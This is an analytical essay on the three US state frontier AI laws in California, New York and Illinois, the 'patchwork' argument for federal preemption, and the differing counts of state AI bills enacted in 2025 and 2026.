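# The patchwork argument and the convergence of US state frontier AI laws

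## What a frontier AI law is, and how three states came to pass one

A frontier AI law, or frontier law, is a statute that places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models because those models could cause catastrophic harm. Three US states have enacted one: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. While legislators debated these laws, opponents warned of a patchwork, in which all fifty states would write different rules for the same few companies. Supporters hoped that other states and the companies themselves would follow California's lead.

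All three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), archived in AGORA's online collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

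### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad set of data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. The same model can run a chatbot, a coding tool and a customer service line. In ordinary usage, frontier models are the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way, and its examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

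All three statutes use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making the model, because developers can count it. They set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. If training achieves 40 percent of that peak, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and 10^26 operations take about 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. That is about 96,000 chips running for a month, or 32,000 for three months. A developer with 10,000 chips would need almost ten months.

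SB 53 orders California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and the criteria for that review suggest why the law counts training operations even though the worry is about what a model can do. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A capability test fails the first criterion because nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, whereas a developer has to plan and pay for computing in advance. However, compute is only a proxy for danger. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised policymakers to keep the ability to change them, including the metric itself.

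The law firm McDermott points out in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that the number matches the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, a Biden administration order that has since been rescinded. Some of the agreement among the states therefore comes from a common federal source.

Under a second test, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, are large frontier developers and have heavier duties. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers.

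This is the main difference between a frontier law and most other state legislation on AI, which regulates particular uses. Utah requires chatbots in various applications to identify themselves as synthetic. California has laws against sexually explicit deepfakes and AI robocall scams (California Governor's Office, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, 2025). In October 2026, Pennsylvania's governor signed a law on deceptive AI-generated advertising (Sidley, 2026). Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2024 aimed at algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring. The legal blog Inside Global Tech contrasted that law's focus on consumers with the focus on public safety in California's frontier bill of the same year. An employer that screens applicants with another company's model may have duties under a law like Colorado's, but using the model does not give it the duties of a frontier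 developer.

### State law, federal law and preemption

US states have broad power to legislate for the health, safety and commerce of their residents, and their laws can bind companies based elsewhere that do business there. Congress can legislate for the whole country within its constitutional powers. State and federal laws normally apply at the same time.

When state and federal law conflict, valid federal law overrides the state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or courts can infer preemption, for example when a company could not obey both laws. Stricter state rules survive if the federal law sets a minimum standard (a "floor"), but not if it sets a maximum (a "ceiling").

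In all three frontier laws, the state attorney general enforces the civil penalties. The attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can sue companies in the state's name. New York's statute, set out in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), creates no right for private individuals to sue over violations.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was considerably tougher than any enacted so far. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train. The dollar threshold probably excluded few models that met the compute threshold. On the chip assumptions above, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost more than $100 million at any rental price above $1.44 per chip-hour.

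Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability for a full shutdown, and write and publish a safety and security protocol, according to the bill text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 1047 was more than a disclosure law because it barred the developer from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable.

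Developers also had to report each safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's regulations and guidance. Penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and 30 percent for repeat violations.

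The staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thought the alarm over the bill was excessive. In their analysis, they called the requirements "not onerous" and noted that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. They also explained that the shutdown duty applied only to models under a developer's own control, which addressed a fear among people who download and modify open models. Silicon Valley lobbyists still fought hard against the bill.

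Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a threshold based on cost and computation singled out the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

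Newsom did not cite the threat of fifty different state rulebooks among his reasons. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public.

### The California report and SB 53

That same month Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to study the matter. Their group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy on June 17, while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

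The report took no position on any bill. It set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", and the practical ones concerned information. Bommasani and colleagues found that AI companies had not settled on transparency norms and that outsiders lacked basic facts about safety practices and testing before release. They favored publication requirements, protection for whistleblowers and third-party evaluators, and a system for reporting harms after release. They also observed that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills that would require published safety protocols and annual audits. Before any of the three statutes existed, they urged states to work toward harmonizing their laws to reduce the burden on developers.

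Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the bill became narrower as it moved through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an intermediate version replaced SB 1047's shutdown duty with a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut its model down. Later amendments, which the committee attributed to opposition concerns, deleted independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The bill retained a published safety framework, transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents and civil penalties. All three state laws share these four elements.

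The politics had changed too. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, became the first major developer to endorse the new bill, and Meta called the law a positive step, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed.

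Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law still used the compute threshold he had criticized. A crude threshold arguably does less damage when it triggers disclosure than when it can stop a release, but the legislature's findings acknowledge that smaller models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may require further legislation. The California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as a model for the nation.

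### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53, according to *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

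Hochul signed the act under an agreement to rewrite it. New York governors and legislators often settle their differences over a bill through a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that changes a law soon after its enactment. Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original act, introduced this amendment on January 8, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. It replaced the substance of the act with provisions close to California's and moved the effective date from ninety days after enactment to January 1, 2027. Commentary on the RAISE Act from 2025 may therefore describe provisions that were later replaced.

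Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The General Assembly sent it to Governor JB Pritzker on June 26, 2026, and he signed it on July 6. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third law on the same core template, plus a mandatory annual audit by an independent third party. California had removed the same requirement from SB 53 a year earlier. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimated the three states together make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market.

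Most of the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later. California's has been the only one of the three laws in force throughout 2026.

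## The patchwork argument and its premises

The patchwork argument starts from the prospect of many different state laws and ends with a call for Congress to preempt them. President Trump gave a short version in the executive order against state AI laws that he signed in December 2025. He declared that state-by-state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, particularly for startups, according to the text in the Federal Register (2025). Applied to frontier laws, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

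1. Many states will pass frontier laws.
2. These laws will differ in substance.
3. Developers will find the differences costly or impossible to reconcile.
4. Only Congress can remove the differences.
5. Therefore, Congress should preempt state frontier laws.

Many of the warnings date from before September 2025, when no state had a frontier law, so the premises began as predictions. One can come true without the next. If fifty states passed identical laws, there would be many state laws, as predicted, but they would not differ from one another.

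### Five meanings of "patchwork"

People who warn of a patchwork may be making any of five claims, and each needs different evidence.

The simplest claim is about the number of state bills. In March 2025, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), told the White House that states had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year and called them a "patchwork of regulations". But a company has no duties under a bill until it becomes law. Trump's phrase "by definition" has a similar weakness. If a patchwork exists wherever states regulate, no evidence could disprove it, but we also could not infer its cost from its existence.

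A second claim is that the laws differ. As the laws stood in October 2025, California gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gave them 72 hours. A developer could meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

Conflict is a stronger claim, because it means that a company cannot obey one state without disobeying another. In a December 2025 X post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), David Sacks, then Trump's special advisor for AI and crypto, wrote that the states' regimes were "often in contradiction with each other". The states named in the site's account of the post had a similar aim, since California, Colorado and Illinois were all trying to penalize algorithmic discrimination. Frontier laws would conflict if, for example, one state ordered a developer to publish a test result that another state ordered it to keep secret.

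Even compatible laws can burden companies, since each may have its own forms, deadlines and definitions. Sacks made this complaint about SB 53 on the *All-In* podcast in autumn 2025. According to MeriTalk, he said the law wasn't bad by itself, but startups would struggle once every state had its own reporting rules. He compared the United States unfavorably with the European Union: "We're gonna have 50. They're gonna have one." His complaint would still apply if every state copied California word for word, unless the states also agreed to accept the same report. Trump described an extreme case when he signed the order, saying that companies could not get "50 different approvals from 50 different states", as Fine Day Radio reported. But the template that the three frontier laws share has no approval step.

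The last claim is that laws change over time. A developer may comply with a law this year and find that the legislature has rewritten it by the next, as New York's did with the RAISE Act. Any single legislature, including Congress, can cause this problem, but a company that operates nationally has to keep up with changes in every state.

### The strictest-state complaint

Some opponents of state regulation have a different worry, that one strict state will set the rules for everybody. Trump voiced both worries in a speech on July 23, 2025. He asked for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating this industry", as Spokane Public Radio (2025) reported. According to News From The States, he also said "You can't have three or four states holding you up" and objected to any state whose standards were too high.

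The link between the two worries is clearest in testimony that Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, gave to a House subcommittee that September. *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025) contrasts AI with pork, the subject of a 2023 Supreme Court case about California's rules on raising pigs. He argued that a pig is still a pig whichever state's rules it is raised under, but a model trained to meet one state's requirements will differ from one trained to meet another's. Training can take months, and "Labs cannot afford to conduct 50 different training runs". A developer would therefore build one model to satisfy the most demanding state and offer it everywhere, so residents of other states would live under rules made by legislators they could not vote out.

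This is a serious objection, but it implies uniformity rather than a patchwork. It applies even if only one state is demanding, and agreement among the states does not answer it. California's supporters hoped for the same mechanism and welcomed the result. Frazier's argument also depends on what the law regulates. A rule about how to train a model changes the product for the whole country, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident can leave the model unchanged.

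### Warnings about frontier laws

The frontier-specific warning appeared during the fight over SB 1047. On August 21, 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener to oppose the bill and call for federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws" (OpenAI, 2024). He limited the point to frontier models and accepted that states could legislate on hiring bias and deepfakes.

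Most of Kwon's case was about national security. He argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That fairly describes much of the letter, but it doesn't answer Kwon's main objection that a state was the wrong body to write such rules, whatever they contained.

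The day after Kwon's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill. It warned that "a potential new patchwork of regulations", combined with duties that might be impossible to meet, could hinder the use of open-source models. It was especially concerned about small businesses that build on those models.

The fullest statement of the patchwork argument came from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) proposed that Congress regulate the design, construction and performance of AI models while states enforce their existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and crime. His warning about a patchwork covered state laws on model development in general, including frontier laws. He asked readers to imagine a messaging company that had to offer different products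 in Florida and California, so that a traveler's phone worked differently in each state.

Perault wrote that harm could follow "if even a handful of states" took divergent approaches to model governance. He thought the burden would fall mainly on startups, because large platforms "typically have the resources and experience to manage it". He pointed out that some startups have no full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers off product work to comply with a new state law.

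The frontier laws that states later enacted exempt most of those startups. In September 2025, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz attacked SB 53, warning of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes that startups don't have the resources to navigate". Thomas Woodside, whose organization, the Secure AI Project, cosponsored SB 53, called the concern "overblown" (Nolan 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, Fortune) because the law applies only to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing for a model, and its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded startup could still cross the compute threshold, but it could probably afford legal help to comply.

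Andreessen Horowitz's objections also went beyond the differences between state laws. Its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), urged policymakers to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. A single federal frontier law would end the patchwork but still be open to this objection.

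Google filed its own comments that month and asked the administration to preempt a "chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". In the filing itself, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Google asked for federal legislation against a patchwork of state laws in general, "especially for frontier AI development".

OpenAI's argument had changed since Kwon's letter. Lehane's count of 781 covered AI bills of every kind, but he asked for relief from only a small part of them. Companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership would receive preemption from state rules "that focus on frontier model security (e.g., CA SB 1047)". His only example, SB 1047, was a bill that Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Lehane added in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

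### Warnings about all AI laws

Most of the politicians who used the argument, and many trade groups, were talking about every kind of state AI law. The privacy association IAPP found that companies and industry groups, in their March 2025 filings, frequently cited a count of nearly 800 AI bills. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reported that the submissions shared a request for consistent rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. Meta, one of the companies in that roundup, welcomed SB 53 six months later.

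In April 2025 the think tank TechFreedom applied the warning to state rules on automated decision-making. In its *TF Public Comment on Privacy Working Group Request for Information* (2025), it wrote of state laws "layering on multiple sets of conflicting obligations" and repeated the strictest-state complaint, predicting that all American companies would have to comply with one state's regulation.

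That summer the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, urged senators to keep the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the budget bill, and the Club for Growth said California and Colorado should not "regulate AI to death". Both statements appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In September, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, said the idea was "not at all dead" and argued that fragmented standards would be a compliance nightmare for developers, according to Biometric Update. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* lists preventing "a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation" as one of the five pillars of the legislative framework he published that month.

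Adam Thierer, who appeared at the same House hearing as Frazier, warned of a "confusing patchwork" of state and local proposals. His written statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony*, cited Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had asked Congress to preempt laws such as his own state's. Polis had complained that Colorado's law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers". A company could face that problem even if Colorado were the only state with an AI law.

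In November 2025, Trump called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Axios, *Trump backs ban on state AI laws*, 2025). In his order the following month, he singled out only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. Sacks defended the order in an interview by describing "fifty different states running in fifty different directions" (Insurance Journal, 2025). In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt unduly burdensome state AI laws in favor of one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones" (quoted in Free State Foundation, 2026).

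Laws on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes apply to a great many businesses and may vary widely, while frontier laws apply to a few developers. Counting chatbot bills therefore cannot establish the case for preempting frontier laws, and agreement among three frontier laws cannot show that state rules on chatbots are harmless.

### People who shared the worry and accepted state law

Anthropic backed SB 53 even though it wanted a federal standard. Nolan reported that when Newsom signed the law, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said federal standards were still important to prevent a patchwork of state rules, but praised California's framework for balancing public safety with innovation. Clark could accept every prediction in the patchwork argument and still disagree, as he did, with its usual proponents about what a state should do while Congress has not acted.

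In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom that the country had to choose between national standards and a patchwork drawn from "some subset of the 1,000" bills in state legislatures. But it also asked California to build "a national model for other states to follow". It proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant if the developer had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice for AI (summarized in OpenAI, 2025). California could adopt such a rule without Congress, which weakens the claim that only Congress can solve the patchwork problem.

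In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *The State of State AI Law* that states could create the feared compliance patchwork if they ended up with "dramatically different approaches", but could lay the groundwork for harmonized standards if they converged on similar principles.

They had three bills in front of them: SB 53, the RAISE Act as New York's legislature had passed it, and a Michigan bill from Republican Representative Sarah Lightner. All three would have made large developers publish their safety protocols. Beyond that they varied:

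- New York's bill would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The other two had no such ban.
- Michigan's bill alone required an annual third-party audit.
- California and New York required incident reports to the state. Michigan did not.
- California and Michigan protected whistleblowers. New York did not.
- California's coverage depended on training compute, while New York and Michigan used spending of at least $100 million on training.

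Phillips-Robins and Singer did not define "dramatically", and the bills they compared could have supported either forecast. The states agreed that developers should disclose their safety practices but disagreed about whether a state should be able to stop a release. Phillips-Robins and Singer's version of the argument is useful because it leaves the second premise open until there are final texts to compare.

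### CCIA's comparison of SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made the argument with actual texts in hand. It had joined a coalition letter against California's bill, which the trade group TechNet also opposed, and had asked Hochul to veto New York's. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) appeared on October 14, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53 and before New York rewrote the RAISE Act. Its main comparisons were these:

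| | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the law addresses | More than 50 casualties, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for repeats |
| Duty before release | No equivalent to New York's | Safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm |

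CCIA concluded that companies "may face a medley of compliance burdens" and that the two texts gave a glimpse of how diverse state regulation might become. The comparison is good evidence that the texts differed, since the duty to install safeguards was a real departure from a disclosure law. CCIA objected that New York gave no criteria for an adequate safeguard, so a developer would have had to guess what the state required.

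CCIA's comparison is weaker evidence that the two laws conflict. A company could have reported within 72 hours, used the lower casualty threshold and installed New York's safeguards, and nothing on the list would have put it in breach of California law. The higher penalties made violations more expensive but did not require different conduct. CCIA also called New York's casualty threshold of 100 more stringent, although California's threshold of 50 covers more incidents. California's planned public computing cluster, also on the list, was a state program that placed no burden on developers.

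CCIA also criticized both bills for focusing on large developers, since smaller ones can build risky models too. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opposition. McCune, for example, argued that SB 53 would squeeze out startups, and covering small developers to satisfy CCIA would have strengthened that argument.

By December 2026, all three frontier laws had been enacted, and CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, was still warning about differing state requirements. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel where he gave an example of actual conflict. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or retaining the personal information needed to do it. The patchwork argument depends on contradictions of this kind, but this one comes from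 another field of law. On AI, Schruers said states might define AI products differently. The news report is short and may have left out other examples he gave.

### What would count against each premise

The prediction that many states will pass frontier laws is wrong if only a few do so over several legislative sessions. Only enacted frontier laws should count, since bills on other uses of AI are weak evidence about it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's order but had stepped back from earlier, wider-ranging attempts. The count could also be low partly because the threat of preemption discouraged legislators who would otherwise have acted. And three laws would be enough for Perault's "handful" if they diverged.

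The patchwork argument assumes that the state laws differ in substance, which can be checked by comparing the enacted texts. Matching definitions, thresholds and duties would count against this premise. A difference is substantive if it changes what a developer has to do, such as hiring an auditor, and minor if it only changes where a report is sent. Bills are poor evidence because legislatures and governors amend them before they become law.

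The third premise makes two claims, one about impossibility and one about cost. A single pair of duties that a developer cannot obey together would prove that reconciliation is impossible, at least in part, and a thorough comparison that finds no such pair would count heavily against that claim. Cost is harder to measure. It should be measured as what a second or third state law adds for a developer that already complies with the first, because the first law's cost is the cost of being regulated at all, which a federal law would also impose. If developers can use one safety framework and one reporting process in every state, the added cost is probably small. Withdrawn products, delayed releases or separate versions of a model for different states would suggest that it is large. CCIA claims that preempting state laws would produce a $600 billion gain, but this figure would help only if it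 separated frontier laws from other state laws.

If states remove the differences between their laws themselves, they disprove the claim that only Congress can do so. They might copy each other's texts, amend their laws to match, or accept compliance with an outside standard, as OpenAI suggested. Courts might also remove differences because, as Perault noted, the Constitution may bar state laws that significantly burden interstate commerce even when Congress has not acted. The more cautious claim that only Congress can guarantee uniformity is harder to refute, because any state that adopts a common template can later abandon it.

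Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a fifth, that uniformity is worth more than what the states would otherwise achieve. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this as the central disagreement that September. Supporters of preemption expect differing state rules to slow innovation, while opponents think policy experiments are more valuable than uniformity when the technology is changing fast. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who appeared on the panel with Schruers, sided with the opponents and called the states "laboratories of democracy". Evidence that one state had tried a rule and others had learned from it would support his view.

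The argument also leaves open how strict a national standard should be. Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" one. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the third panelist, proposed that Congress match the strongest existing state protections and let ordinary preemption resolve any direct conflicts. Companies would have a common standard under either plan, so the patchwork is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

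## How many states acted, on frontier models and on other uses of AI

The first premise of the patchwork argument is that many states will pass frontier laws. By December 2026, three had done so. States pass well over a hundred AI laws a year, but almost all concern other subjects, such as deepfakes, chatbots and the government's use of AI.

### Counts of all state AI bills

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Trevor Wagener, the trade group's chief economist, tallied these figures from a list by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Every state had at least one bill, and forty enacted at least one. NCSL had last updated the list on July 10, 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and none of the 131 laws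 was a frontier law.

Other organizations counted the same year and got different totals. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, published a November tally in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) and full-year figures in *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) gives the count kept by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which he directs. The law firm Goodwin's overview, *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), cites a Stanford report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) has by far the lowest figures.

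| Count | Bills introduced in 2025 | Laws enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA, from a list dated July 10 | 1,134 | 131 |
| MultiState, November 21 | 1,136 | 136 |
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 144 |
| Stanford, cited by Goodwin | not given | 150 |
| Brennen, full year | not given | 159 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 |

The counts differ partly because of timing. MultiState added 72 bills and eight laws between its November tally and its year-end report. The definition of an AI bill matters more. MultiState includes study task forces, budget items, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition, while the Future of Privacy Forum counted only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. The Forum's 20 "enacted" bills also include some that had passed the legislature but that governors may not have signed yet.

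Legislative procedure causes smaller differences between the counts. In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers. MultiState counted New York's pairs twice as bills but only once as laws. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes bills carried over from 2024. Some of the remaining differences come from rounding. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) opens with nearly 1,200 bills and 150 laws, then gives over 1,200 and almost 150 a few paragraphs later.

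Whichever total is right, most of these laws impose no duties on AI companies. Of the 144 laws in MultiState's final count, 67 dealt with deepfakes, usually by punishing the people who make or share them. Another 22 placed duties only on government bodies, and 27 placed no duties on anyone. Only 28 contained specific mandates for private companies that build or use AI. Two of those, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were frontier laws, about 1 percent of the AI laws that states passed that year.

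The bills that failed had a similar mix. The most common theme in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* was the public sector's own use of AI, with 223 bills. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that NCSL classed 589 of the 2025 bills as concerned with the private sector, up from 86 in 2023. Still, about half of the bills in the usually cited total have little to do with private companies.

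Supporters of preemption still measure the patchwork by the number of bills. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cited over 1,100 bills as evidence of a "growing patchwork of state regulations". The Consumer Federation of America (2025) objected that very few of the bills became law, and CCIA's own table supports this. By July 2025, Massachusetts had passed none of the 54 AI bills it had considered and New York had passed five of 131, though North Dakota had passed ten of 12.

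Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups. Despite the increase in bills, Brennen counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. His count leaves out the Illinois frontier law, which Pritzker signed five days later, and everything California passed in the autumn. CCIA (2026) reported in December that California had enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas (AI imitations of a real person's voice or likeness).

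### Frontier laws and serious attempts

Each session, "only a handful" of bills address catastrophic harm from the most capable models, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In the Future of Privacy Forum's chart of 2025 bills, 2.9 percent fall under frontier or foundation models, which would be about six of 210. Another 5.4 percent fall under AI safety, a separate category that may include a few similar bills.

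| State | Bill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California | SB 53 | Became law in September 2025 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Became law in December 2025; the legislature rewrote it in early 2026 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Became law in July 2026 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Became law in 2026, with only a small part on frontier developers |
| Utah | Doug Fiefia's bill | Fiefia withdrew it in 2026 and plans to bring it back |
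| Michigan | HB 4668 | Has not become law |
| Massachusetts | S. 2630 | Has not become law |

Connecticut is difficult to count. Its SB 5 is a broad AI law that covers chatbots and young people's safety and creates a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test products under relaxed requirements. Brennen wrote that, for frontier developers, Connecticut adopted just one narrow provision of the California and New York model, whistleblower protection. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the law's approach as internal risk reporting plus whistleblower protection. Connecticut does not require developers to assess catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state or hire auditors.

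SB 5 therefore places a duty on frontier developers without using the shared template. Counting it would raise the number of states with frontier laws from three to four, but SB 5 adds much less to a developer's work than a fourth full statute would. CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lamont signed it. The warning was about the whole bill, and it applies better to the chatbot rules than to the few lines on frontier developers.

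New Jersey and Georgia also appear in lists of AI safety laws or bills, though neither has a frontier law. The map caption in MultiState's article on Illinois names New Jersey as the third state to pass an AI safety law, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since the article is about Illinois becoming the third. In July 2026 Brennen listed New Jersey, Massachusetts and California as states where legislators were still considering significant proposals on frontier models or chatbots. CCIA listed Georgia's SB 9 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act under "safety guardrails". That category covers rules on using advanced models as well as developing them, so the listing does not show that SB 9 is a frontier bill.

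### What stopped the other bills

Utah offers the clearest evidence of White House pressure. Fiefia's bill would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, much as California's law does. The White House told Utah lawmakers in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill stalled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*. Fiefia later withdrew it. The timing suggests that the memo mattered, particularly since Republicans control Utah's legislature, but the bill might have failed anyway.

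Fiefia intends to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. At the December panel with Schruers and Butler, he said Utah lawmakers were also considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, Keith reported. Yet he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep control of issues such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. He told the panel that states have stepped in because Congress has not acted.

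Michigan's HB 4668 is the bill from Phillips-Robins and Singer's comparison. Lawfare (2025) included Massachusetts among the states that had introduced measures similar to SB 1047. Neither state has enacted a frontier law, which is unsurprising because, according to MultiState, less than 15 percent of the bills that state lawmakers introduce become law on average.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center gives Trump's December 2025 executive order more credit, saying it succeeded in rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. Utah fits this account, but Texas is doubtful. The center does not identify the Texas law, and the state's best-known AI statute, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, had already lost many of its private-sector duties when MultiState described it in November 2025, weeks before Trump signed the order. Colorado had been trying to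 soften its law since 2025.

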